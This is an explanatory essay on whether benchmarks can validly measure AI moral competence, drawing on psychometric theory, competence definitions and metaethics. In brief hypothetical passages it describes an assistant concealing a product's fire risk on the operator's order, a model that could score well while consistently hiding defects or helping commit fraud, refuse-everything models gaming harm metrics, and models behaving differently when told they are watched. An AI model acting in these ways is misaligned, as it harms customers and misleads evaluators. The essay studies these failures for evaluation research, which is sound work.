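# Construct validity of moral-behaviour benchmarks for AI systems

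## What does it mean for a moral benchmark to be valid?

A moral benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how AI systems handle questions of right and wrong. Most of these benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as sending emails or running code. The tasks range from one-sentence scenarios with a yes-or-no answer to long dilemmas that call for written advice. Developers report the result as a number, which readers often take as a measure of how moral the system is. Construct validity concerns whether that interpretation is justified, and psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability.

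### What a score of 85% could mean

Here is an invented item in the format of the ETHICS dataset, a large collection of labelled moral scenarios:

> I told my neighbour I would feed her cat while she was in hospital. I went to the beach for the week instead.

The model has to output "wrong" or "not wrong", and the answer key lists "wrong" as the correct label. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 such items and a model matches the key on 85 of them.

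The safest conclusion is that this model produced the expected label on 85 of these 100 items, in this wording, but hardly anyone builds a benchmark to learn only that. A slightly stronger claim is that the model would match the key on about 85% of new items of the same kind, which already requires an argument that the 100 items were a fair sample. Even stronger claims are that the model can tell wrong from permissible conduct in everyday life, that it does so because of what makes the conduct wrong (a promise, a hungry animal, a neighbour who cannot come home), or that it would keep its own commitments when working as an agent. Each of these claims is a different score interpretation, meaning a statement about the model that a reader draws from the same score of 85, and the stronger interpretations need evidence that the weaker ones do not.

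Psychologists use the term "construct" for a property, such as moral competence, that a test's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. People who distrust a tape measure can check which of two tables is longer by pushing them together. They cannot compare the moral competence of two language models this way, because they see only the models' outputs, and an acceptable output can have many causes. For example, a model that correctly labels a broken promise as wrong may have responded to the broken promise itself, or to the word "instead", if that word often marks a failing in items of this type. It may also have reproduced the label from a copy of the test in its training data. Designers therefore have to choose observable responses and a scoring rule to stand for the construct, a choice known as the operationalisation.

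*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric (a rule that sums up performance in a single number) that a research community adopts for comparing methods. The format took hold from the 1980s in speech recognition and machine translation, where the test task was close to the task people wanted done. For example, a transcript with fewer errors is a better transcript. Raji and colleagues argue that developers of later benchmarks for "general" abilities, such as language understanding, used whatever tasks were at hand instead of choosing them from a theory of the ability. The same criticism applies to moral benchmarks, because morality is at least as broad and as hard to define.

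### Testing for a property that nobody can observe

Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term among psychologists, who had the same difficulty measuring anxiety, hostility and intelligence that researchers now have measuring morality in AI systems. If everyone accepts some outside standard, called a criterion, researchers can correlate the test with it. If everyone accepts a definite universe of content, they can sample items from it systematically. Construct validation becomes necessary when no criterion or universe of content seems fully adequate. This is the case for moral competence, since there is no trusted register of which models are truly moral and no agreed catalogue of moral situations.

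Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. If somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, there are other possible explanations; X could instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add hypothetical correlations of .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or value orientation, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. Confidence that X measures anxiety grows if the theory of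 anxiety explains both the correlations and the lack of them.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws relating a construct to other constructs and to observations. A small network for moral competence might predict that higher-scoring models also give better advice in open conversation, that a model's label for the cat item changes if the neighbour had cancelled the request, and that the label stays the same if the neighbour has a different name. Any of these predictions could fail. In their view, a developer whose network has no connection to observations has only rationalised the test.

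The network also has to be public, because people who mean different things by a word will read the same evidence differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence then convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. "Moral" is far more disputed. A researcher who equates morality with avoiding harm and another who also counts loyalty and promise-keeping could look at the same correlations and disagree about whether a benchmark is valid.

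Human judgements may help validate a moral test even though they are fallible, as the history of the thermometer suggests. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Observers then found that they could agree on the readings, that the readings made other regularities clearer (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and eventually that kinetic theory explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over their sense of touch. A moral benchmark can fairly easily show rough agreement with human judgement and produce scores that observers agree on. It is much less clear what other regularities those scores would make clearer.

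Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose that theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance, or spread in scores, that two measures have in common, so at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, then .60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound, and creativity accounts for an estimated 36% to 84% of the variance. Applying this method to morality requires a theory of which abilities are independent of moral competence. Moral competence can hardly be independent of all knowledge, since a model that didn't know cats need feeding would have no basis for calling the beach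 holiday wrong.

Psychologists have not validated their own measures very thoroughly. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Developers therefore cannot assume that a questionnaire designed for humans has established validity that carries over to a language model.

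### Kinds of evidence

Early writers treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types, and a test author could pick one. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single overall judgement that draws on several sorts of evidence. For moral benchmarks the main ones are these:

- Content evidence shows that the items cover the construct, so that a test of everyday morality includes promises, honesty, fairness and care and does not consist of 100 variations on hitting people.
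- Response-process evidence shows that answers come about in the way the interpretation assumes, for example that the label on the cat item depends on the promise and the hungry cat.
- Evidence from internal structure shows that the items hang together, and add up to a score, as the theory predicts: if honesty is a single trait, models that do well on honesty about money should tend to do well on honesty between friends.
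- Evidence from relations to other measures is convergent when a moral benchmark agrees with another test of moral judgement in a different format, and discriminant when it departs from tests of something else, such as spelling.
- Predictive evidence shows that the score forecasts behaviour outside the test, for instance that a model with high marks on promises honours more of the commitments it makes while managing someone's calendar.

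Messick's own list also includes generalisability across groups, settings and tasks, and the social consequences of using the scores. He counts bad consequences against validity when they come from a flaw in the measurement. If a clinic chose a model as a counsellor because of its high score on a moral test that left out everything to do with distressed people, any harm resulting from that omission would be evidence against the test.

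Internal structure is the easiest thing on this list to misread, because strong correlations among items look like a sign of quality. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that it supports an interpretation only where the theory calls for it. A hundred near-copies of the cat item would be highly consistent but would cover little more than the original. Adding up the items also needs a justification. Messick points out that an ordinary total lets good performance on some algebra skills compensate for poor performance on others. This may be harmless in algebra, but in a moral test it would let a model make up for approving of cruelty by being excellent on punctuality, which few moral theories allow.

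Response processes deserve more attention than they usually get. Cronbach and Meehl mention "empathy" tests that scored people on how well they predicted a stranger's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several general habits in how the test-taker perceived anybody, so they were not evidence of insight into a particular person. Cronbach and Meehl also use changes in instructions to examine what a test measures. If scores differ widely between "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", the test reflects typical behaviour only to a limited extent. The equivalent for a language model is to tell it in the prompt that an ethics committee will read its answers.

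### How a test goes wrong

Messick names two threats to construct validity and holds that both affect every assessment. The first is under-representation, where the test omits part of the construct or samples it too thinly. For example, a benchmark made up only of questions about whether an act is wrong doesn't test whether a system notices that a situation raises a moral question. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the construct.

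Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. It makes a test too hard when long, convoluted sentences confuse a model that would have handled the moral question if it were worded plainly. It makes a test too easy when the format contains clues, or when some test-takers are already familiar with the material, such as a well-known passage in a reading test. In an extreme case from outside ethics, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks, according to a finding cited in *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a preprint on evaluating AI agents. A moral test that rewards the absence of harmful output has the same weakness, because a model that refuses every request produces very little harm.

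A test can also over-represent something in two ways, which call for different repairs. The first is to give part of the moral domain too much weight. Suppose 80 of 100 items concern physical harm and 20 concern fairness, and a model gets 72 of the harm items right (90%) and 13 of the fairness items (65%). Its total is 85, but it would be 77.5 if the two topics counted equally. Every item does concern morality, so the repair is to change the proportions. Caban cites a similar imbalance in AI testing more generally, from an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against a taxonomy of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. Evading human oversight and self-replication had no coverage.

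In the other sense, the test treats non-moral matters as moral. An item whose key marks it "wrong" to eat soup with a dessert spoon measures knowledge of table manners. Reweighting does not fix this, so the item has to be removed. Messick describes irrelevant variance in general, his second threat, as the assessment being too broad, so this second sense is a special case of it. The first sense belongs with his demand that tasks represent the domain.

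Deciding what is irrelevant to a test requires an argument about what the test is meant to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of "mathematical power" as American mathematics teachers defined it. Tact may similarly contaminate a test of moral judgement but be part of what a test of moral advice should measure.

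### A steady score can be steadily wrong

Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. It is easier to check than validity, and people often report it instead.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 scenarios, half with the correct answer "wrong" and half with "not wrong". Model A outputs "wrong" whenever a scenario contains a violent word. Violent words appear in 42 of the 50 wrong acts and 7 of the 50 permissible ones, so Model A gets 42 + 43 = 85 answers right on every run. Model B responds to more of the morally relevant features, but inconsistently. The designers then rewrite the scenarios so that violent words are equally common in both halves, for example by having the narrator kill weeds or beat a friend at chess in the permissible ones.

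| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Mean on rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 78 | 66 | 74 | 72 | 71 |

Model A's score is perfectly reliable but has nothing to do with moral competence; on the rewritten items it does no better than chance. Model B's single runs differ by up to 12 points, which is a defect because luck could decide whether one run places it above or below a rival at 72. Its average is still more informative about moral judgement than Model A's. Low reliability limits what anyone can conclude from a score, but even a highly reliable score may not measure moral competence.

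Agreement between raters does not establish validity either. Caban points out that when a language model generates tasks with a hidden skew, raters can agree on every score while the test measures something other than the intended ability.

### Must the property exist?

So far, validity has depended on how good the evidence is, a view Messick states explicitly. For him, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, never to the test itself, and it can change as evidence comes in. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects this view. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in the attribute cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other tests may help us find out whether that is so, but they don't constitute validity.

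*The end of construct validity* presses the objection using phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then interpretations of phlogiston measures were valid in the 17th century and became invalid when the theory fell. It seems more natural to say that nobody ever measured phlogiston, because it doesn't exist. A defender of Messick's account can reply that the evidence once justified an interpretation that turned out to be false, as often happens in science. But then "valid" no longer implies that the test measures the thing it is supposed to measure. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, compares the two concepts of validity, one a property of instruments and the other a property of inferences, and relates both to scientific realism, roughly the view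 that good theories describe unobservable things that really exist.

With people, we can often set this dispute aside. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute *of people*, and few of us doubt that people differ in honesty or kindness, whatever a given questionnaire measures. We have no such starting point for language models. A model's answers to moral questions might come from something unified enough to be called moral competence, or equally from thousands of separate regularities in its training text that happen to produce acceptable answers on familiar cases.

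Suppose that across ten models, a moral benchmark correlates .70 with human ratings of the models' advice and .60 with good conduct in a simulated office. On Cronbach and Meehl's approach, this counts in favour of the benchmark. But if the models differ mainly in size, and larger models do better at nearly everything, these correlations would appear even if there were no such thing as moral competence. Messick would therefore ask for discriminant evidence, and a strong correlation with a mathematics test would point to general ability as the explanation. Such checks can only rule out rival explanations that people have thought of. If all of those have been ruled out but the mechanism is still unknown, Messick's view permits a provisional claim that the benchmark measures moral competence. On Borsboom and colleagues' view, the benchmark may or may not be valid, and nobody yet knows which.

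The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores. Messick thinks direct probes of those processes are possibly the most illuminating evidence. For a language model, this means experiments such as changing only the fact that makes an act wrong and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

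Whether the measured attribute exists matters more for some claims than for others. A developer may claim only moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs for whatever reason. A tendency to give acceptable answers to a defined range of questions is a real feature of a model, and a fair sample of those questions is most of what is needed to measure it. Moral competence means producing acceptable outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. A claim of competence is therefore partly a claim about causes, so a developer who reports an 85% score as a measure of competence needs to explain what produced the acceptable answers.

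## What is the moral competence that the tests are meant to measure?

Researchers define moral competence in several ways, and the definitions call for different tests. Some definitions cover only what a system does. Others also cover why it does it, and the most demanding add motivation, concern for other people or responsibility.

Suppose a shop sells refurbished electric bicycles through a chat assistant built on a language model. The shop tells the assistant not to mention that some batteries in its Tourer bicycles have overheated while charging. A customer asks whether she can charge a Tourer overnight in the hallway of her flat. The assistant replies that some of these batteries have overheated and advises her not to leave one charging while she sleeps. Most people would find this reply morally acceptable, but they could still disagree about whether it is evidence of moral competence.

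### Performance and competence

A pupil who copies the correct answer to a maths problem gets the mark without showing that they can do the maths. Haas and colleagues drew a similar distinction for AI, between moral performance and moral competence, in a roadmap published in *Nature* in February 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. When an assistant warns a customer about a battery's fire risk, the warning is a good performance, but it shows competence only if the fire risk and the customer's question led to it. An assistant that adds a safety warning to every answer about batteries would give the same reply.

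As with the cat item, testers can separate the two explanations by changing the facts. May gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable as part of a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want test questions with many details that testers can change, some morally relevant and some not. In the bicycle case, a tester could add that the shop has replaced every faulty battery, and the advice against overnight charging should then change. The advice should stay the same if the customer writes on a Tuesday or wants the bicycle in green. An assistant that warns about all batteries would fail the first check. Passing every check would show that the assistant's replies depend on the right facts, but it might still be imitating patterns in its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

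A model can match human answers without being morally competent. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A model that predicts popular moral verdicts may likewise reproduce popular moral errors.

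Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the roadmap starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, so in Chomsky's cases performance tends to fall short of competence. With language models, the main worry is that performance exceeds competence. We often attribute a person's good answers to competence, but Freire and colleagues argue that we cannot assume the same of a model.

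Models can also do worse on a test than their competence allows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of false-belief tests, which examine whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer in the required format even if it assigns suitable probabilities to the possible answers. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because human participants may get instructions and practice trials that the models do not. A single failure in the bicycle case would therefore not prove incompetence, especially if a strict word limit had cut off the warning.

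### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and treats moral competence as its most important part. He divides competence into an analytical side, which is recognising and understanding reasons and so knowing which actions they support, and a practical side, which is being disposed to take those actions.

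A test of analytical competence could describe the bicycle shop to a model and ask what the assistant ought to do and why. A test of practical competence has to put the model in the assistant's position, with the shop's instructions, and record what it tells the customer. A model might write an excellent analysis of why concealment is wrong and then conceal the defect, or it might reliably disclose defects but give poor explanations. Lazar adds that moral reasoning sometimes involves "one thought too many", Bernard Williams's phrase for the reasoning of a man who stops to work out whether he may rescue his own wife first.

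Lazar says his group has worked mostly on analytical competence, and he calls this a bet that might prove wrong. He notes that people who want to behave better do not usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct route. A high score for written moral analysis is therefore evidence of analytical competence only. Anyone who uses it to predict how an agent will behave needs further evidence that agents who analyse moral questions well also behave well.

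### One case or many

Lazar's other division separates local competence, which is reasoning well about a particular case, from global competence, which is reasoning across cases in a way that makes sense as a whole. Local competence involves noticing the morally relevant features, connecting them with reasons, and combining the reasons into a sound argument for a sensible conclusion. Global competence has three dimensions:

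- Consistency means giving the same output for the same input. If ten customers ask the question about the Tourer in identical words, they should all get the warning.
- Robustness means giving the same output when only a morally irrelevant detail changes, such as the customer's spelling or how friendly she is.
- Coherence means that judgements on relevantly different cases fit together. An assistant that discloses the battery fault but hides a more dangerous brake fault owes us some explanation of the difference.

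Coherence matters most to Lazar because current models can easily generate a justification for any side of a single problem. If the justifications also have to fit together across many cases, there is more reason to think they reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Following John Rawls, he describes a process of adjusting judgements to fit one another, in which an apparent contradiction is a reason to revise something, which may be an earlier judgement.

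Lazar considers the objection that requiring coherence holds AI to a higher standard than people, who are rarely coherent. He replies that courts, employers and other people's reactions keep human incoherence in check, and that human limits should not determine what we aim for in AI. This is a good argument for wanting coherent AI systems, but it is less clear that the argument makes coherence part of moral competence, since we do not usually call people morally incompetent because their views on two difficult cases clash. Test designers have to decide whether they are measuring coherence as part of the construct or as a separate property that makes a system easier to trust.

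Consistency also raises the question of what has the competence. Suppose the assistant discloses the battery defect in 80% of runs. If the shop generated 11 independent replies each time and used the majority answer, customers would get the warning about 99% of the time. Lazar asks whether the variation makes the model incompetent or whether the combined answer is its true answer. For the shop's customers, the answer depends on whether the shop uses the majority vote, because without it one in five would not be told about the defect.

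In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) evaluate whole configurations, meaning the model together with its tools, surrounding software and sampling settings. They found that changing only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, could shift the violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. A score reported for a model may therefore apply only to the configuration tested.

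### Competence as a set of abilities

Other researchers break competence into parts that they can test one at a time. Kilov and colleagues asked models and people to write answers covering five abilities. In the bicycle case, they would look like this:

1. Identifying the morally relevant features: the fire risk, the customer's direct question and the shop's instruction, but not the colour of the frame.
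2. Weighting them: the risk of a fire at night counts for more than a lost sale.
3. Assigning reasons to them: the fire risk matters because people could die, and the question matters because the customer is relying on the answer.
4. Combining the reasons into an overall judgement: the assistant should tell her.
5. Recognising missing information: it would help to know whether her bicycle has one of the affected batteries.

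The first four correspond closely to Lazar's local competence. The fifth is an addition that gives credit for asking a question in cases where most benchmarks require a verdict.

Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to *act* in accordance with moral principles, yet their experiments compare written analyses. A model plausibly needs the five abilities to act well, but it could have all five and still follow the shop's instruction.

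In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest identified four components that a person needs in order to behave morally. If a human shop assistant were in the AI's place, moral sensitivity would be realising that the question about the hallway concerns someone's safety. Moral judgement would be concluding that the customer ought to know. Moral motivation would be caring more about telling the customer than about the manager's approval, and moral character would be having the persistence and courage to speak up while the manager is listening. A failure in any of the four can leave the customer uninformed, so excellent judgement does not make up for a lack of motivation. The five abilities of Kilov and colleagues cover sensitivity and judgement but omit motivation and character, so by Rest's account a test of those five under-represents moral competence.

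The last two components are hard to apply to language models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language-model abilities, includes moral judgement, motivation and implementation as subskills, which closely resemble three of Rest's components. It defines moral motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its actual outputs. Testers can observe this consistency, but it is not what Rest meant by motivation. An assistant that declares loyalty to the shop above all else and then hides the defect would meet this definition. The definition of implementation mentions fear and "ego strength", and it is unclear what in a model's output would show either. The nearest observable equivalent may be whether the assistant keeps disclosing the defect after the manager repeats the order and threatens to replace it.

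In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu avoid the problem by choosing four components that do not depend on feelings: expertise (knowledge of moral issues and credible arguments), sensitivity, coherence between beliefs and choices, and transparency about guiding values. Transparency, which is not on the other lists, would require the bicycle assistant to be open about the values it works under, for example by telling the customer that the shop restricts what it may discuss.

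Hubbard and colleagues also define sensitivity differently from Kilov and colleagues. They want a model to recognise a moral issue when the user has not asked for moral advice, as with the customer who only asked about charging. Kilov and colleagues tell the respondent that there is a moral issue and ask what it is. Two benchmarks could therefore both report a score for "moral sensitivity" but measure different abilities.

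### Does competence require agency?

Some philosophers would say that all these tests overlook motive. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer, but only because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts correctly and may fully understand what fairness requires, but Kant denied that his conduct had moral worth. On a similar view of competence, an assistant that warns the customer without caring what happens to her lacks something essential, however good its reasoning.

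Freire and colleagues describe this as the strong sense of moral competence, which belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They conclude that current language models do not have it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a detailed argument for a closely related conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
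2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind constitutes the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to regard actions as their own.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

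Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. According to Keshet, a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. If the bicycle assistant writes "I will always tell you about safety problems", readers can interpret the sentence as a promise, but nothing in the system has committed to keeping it. Randomness in how models select words does not change this, because an output can be unpredictable without being chosen. Keshet applies the same argument to models that generate reasoning steps before they answer, because the same mechanism produces the steps.

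If competence requires such agency, no text-based test could establish it, because a system with commitments and a system without them could produce identical transcripts, however many items the test included. An agent test in a simulated shop would face the same difficulty.

Keshet's argument concerns responsibility, so it needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about competence. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and produce appropriate judgements, from moral agency, which includes acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility. Someone can agree that it makes no sense to blame the bicycle assistant and still want to know whether it can tell a fire risk from a scratched frame. Keshet also accepts that people can evaluate a model's outputs by moral standards.

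The fourth premise is the most disputed. Keshet supports it partly by describing how models learn to predict the next word from statistical regularities in text. But we cannot infer what a model learns from the simplicity of its training objective. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its moves. They rightly add that this representation falls short of human understanding. Keshet's description of training also omits reinforcement learning, in which developers reward or penalise the model's own outputs. Keshet could answer that rewards do not create a point of view either, but that would need a separate argument.

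Philosophers also disagree about whether agency requires consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)* describes an accommodating position on which a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the rationality, interactivity and normative judgement that moral agency requires. If that position is right, behaviour could count as evidence of agency.

The requirements of the strong view also differ in how well a test can measure them. If motivation means whether the system puts the shop's orders or the customer's safety first when they conflict, testers can partly observe it. They have no accepted way to observe whether a system feels concern. Responsibility depends partly on whether it makes sense to hold the system to account, and testers could not determine that from any set of its answers. A developer who claims competence in the strong sense would therefore need a philosophical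 argument as well as a benchmark.

### Is acceptable behaviour enough?

The opposite view is that none of this matters for deployment. The warning protects the customer whatever produced it, so the shop only needs to know how reliably the assistant gives acceptable replies. This view has the advantage that reliability can be observed, and it avoids disputes about understanding and consciousness.

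The word "reliably" is difficult because it covers situations that nobody has tested. May and his co-authors argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". An assistant that warns about a battery because of the fire risk should also warn about a dangerous brake or child seat, but one that has only a habit of warning about batteries may not. Lazar makes a similar point about agents, which face far more kinds of situation than any list of rules could cover. He concedes that developers can simplify the problem by limiting what a system can do or where it works. If an assistant answers questions about only 40 bicycles, the shop can test it on nearly every known defect, and acceptable behaviour may well be enough. A general-purpose agent can't be tested that thoroughly, so even someone who cares only about its behaviour has reason to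 ask what causes it.

Libert and colleagues take a position between these views. They assess competence "from behavior alone", with almost no moral standard, by asking whether a system follows a coherent policy. Their conditions are:

- Verdict stability: rewording a scenario does not change the decision.
- Monotonicity: as one morally relevant quantity increases, such as the amount of harm, the decision may switch once but does not go back and forth.
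- Decisiveness: repeated runs do not split close to 50/50.
- Pareto viability: the system does not choose an option when another permitted option is better for everyone involved.

One of the three scenarios used by Libert and colleagues resembles the bicycle case. A technical-support agent, instructed to recommend upgrades to customers whose plan does not suit them, is dealing with a confused elderly customer who earlier declined an upgrade because of the cost. Libert and colleagues varied the wording and raised the price in five steps, up to half of the customer's monthly pension. None of the nine models followed a coherent policy across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took the measured action by 99 percentage points.

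Failing these conditions is a serious flaw under nearly every definition, but meeting them proves little about morality. An assistant could satisfy all four by hiding every defect, however dangerous, whenever the shop forbids disclosure, and revealing every defect whenever the shop allows it. Libert and colleagues accept this limitation, presenting the conditions as a minimum that any aligned system must meet rather than a moral target. The term "moral competence" therefore overstates what they measure, because an assistant that obediently helps commit fraud could get full marks.

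The table applies the main definitions to the bicycle case.

| Definition of competence | Observable evidence in the bicycle case | What a benchmark score could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable acceptable behaviour (moral performance) | The assistant warns customers in a fair sample of the situations it will meet | Why it warns them, or what it would do in situations unlike the sample |
| Acceptable outputs because of morally relevant considerations | The advice changes when the shop replaces the batteries, and stays the same when only the day or the colour changes | That the dependence on relevant facts is more than imitation |
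| Local analytical competence, including the five abilities | A written analysis picks out the fire risk, weighs it, explains why it matters and asks about the battery | That the model would disclose the defect when working for the shop |
| Global competence | Judgements about batteries, brakes and scratched frames fit together, and rewording does not alter them | That the judgements are morally good, or that the model acts on them |
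| Practical competence | The assistant discloses the defect to the customer despite the shop's instruction | That it would do so in other jobs, or outside a simulation |
| Coherent policy | Decisions are stable and decisive, switch at most once as the danger grows, and avoid options that are worse for everyone | That the policy is honest, since consistent concealment can also pass |
| Rest's four components | The assistant notices the safety issue unprompted, judges that the customer should know, puts her safety before the shop's orders and persists under pressure | Motivation or character, if the test asks only for written judgements |
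| Agency with motivation, concern and responsibility | No agreed evidence; the warning fits both a system that cares and one that does not | That the system cares about the customer or can answer for what it does |

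## Can a moral test have right answers?

Any test of moral performance or competence requires somebody to decide which outputs are morally acceptable, and designers record that decision in the answer key. Few readers would argue with the key for the neglected cat or the overheating battery. They might well argue about this invented item:

> My father is 78 and can't cook or wash without help. A hospital abroad has offered me the job I've wanted for ten years, and my brother can only visit at weekends. Would it be wrong to accept?

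If the answer key gives "wrong" as the correct label for an item, a developer who treats the total score as a measure of moral competence has to explain why that label is correct. The fact that five of seven annotators chose it does not obviously explain this.

### The argument that ethics cannot be benchmarked

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argued that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Travis LaCroix is a philosopher and Sasha Luccioni a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published their final version in 2025. The argument belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Its steps are roughly these:

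1. To measure how ethical a system is, a benchmark needs a ground truth, meaning answers that are correct whatever anybody happens to think of them.
2. Such answers exist only if moral realism is true, which means that there are moral facts independent of people's views and conventions. Researchers must also be able to find out what these facts are.
3. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so researchers are not entitled to take it for granted.
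4. The data that researchers use record people's judgements, which are at best a proxy for moral facts.
5. Researchers are therefore not entitled to conclude from a high score that a system is ethical.
6. Even if moral realism is true, AI systems can face an unlimited number of situations, and no dataset covers all the rare ones.
7. It is therefore impossible to benchmark ethics, whether or not moral realism is true.

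LaCroix and Luccioni support the third step with two rival positions. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims are neither true nor false. On one version, "it would be wrong to accept the job" expresses disapproval, as a groan does, so an answer key could record only attitudes. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no objective values, so on their view it would be a mistake to label any item "wrong".

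Steps 3 to 5 concern what researchers may assume, and a moral realist could accept them. The much stronger conclusion that benchmarking is *impossible* relies on steps 2 and 6.

Step 2 depends on a metaethical position that many opponents of realism reject. Constructivists, for example, hold that a moral claim can be correct because people would agree to it under fair conditions, even though no moral facts exist apart from that agreement. On that view, the question about the father could have better and worse answers, and a test could in principle distinguish them.

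LaCroix and Luccioni consider a related objection, that a moral test may not need moral facts, just as developers can train a system to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns do not exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people largely agree about what counts as a unicorn, whereas data on moral opinions would measure only conventions or preferences. But this reply makes accurate data depend on agreement, and people agree about some moral cases at least as firmly as they agree about unicorns. The comparison with unicorns fails for the job abroad, but it is much less clear that it fails for beating a child for fun.

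Step 6, which LaCroix and Luccioni call the long tail problem, does not depend on metaethics, and it is not specific to ethics. A driving test cannot cover every combination of ice, fog and traffic, but we still find driving tests informative. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a chess program in an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, while a system making moral decisions can hurt people. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before deployment, but it does not make the evidence from a limited test meaningless. At one point, LaCroix and Luccioni themselves restrict the claim to benchmarking "with current approaches".

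LaCroix and Luccioni propose speaking of values instead. Values always belong to somebody, so a developer who claims that a system follows certain values has to say which values and whose. LaCroix and Luccioni treat alignment as a problem of delegation. A person or organisation gives a task to an AI system, and the result can go wrong if the system's objective differs from theirs or if one side has information that the other lacks. Suppose a charity for family carers runs an advice assistant. The developer could report that the assistant followed the charity's published values in 90% of test conversations, and readers could understand the claim without first settling whether moral realism is true.

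The claim would also leave open whether the charity's values are good. A debt collector could truthfully report 90% alignment with a policy of frightening elderly debtors. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody still has to work out which values are appropriate, and they criticise AI researchers for neglecting that work. Their proposal makes the moral choice explicit but does not include a method for making it.

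### What most people think

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about self-driving cars. Participants see an unavoidable crash and choose between two outcomes, such as sparing the young or the old, or people of higher or lower social status. Researchers could use the responses as a benchmark by scoring a system on how closely its choices match the average participant's. If participants on average preferred to spare people of higher status, sparing them would be scored as the correct answer.

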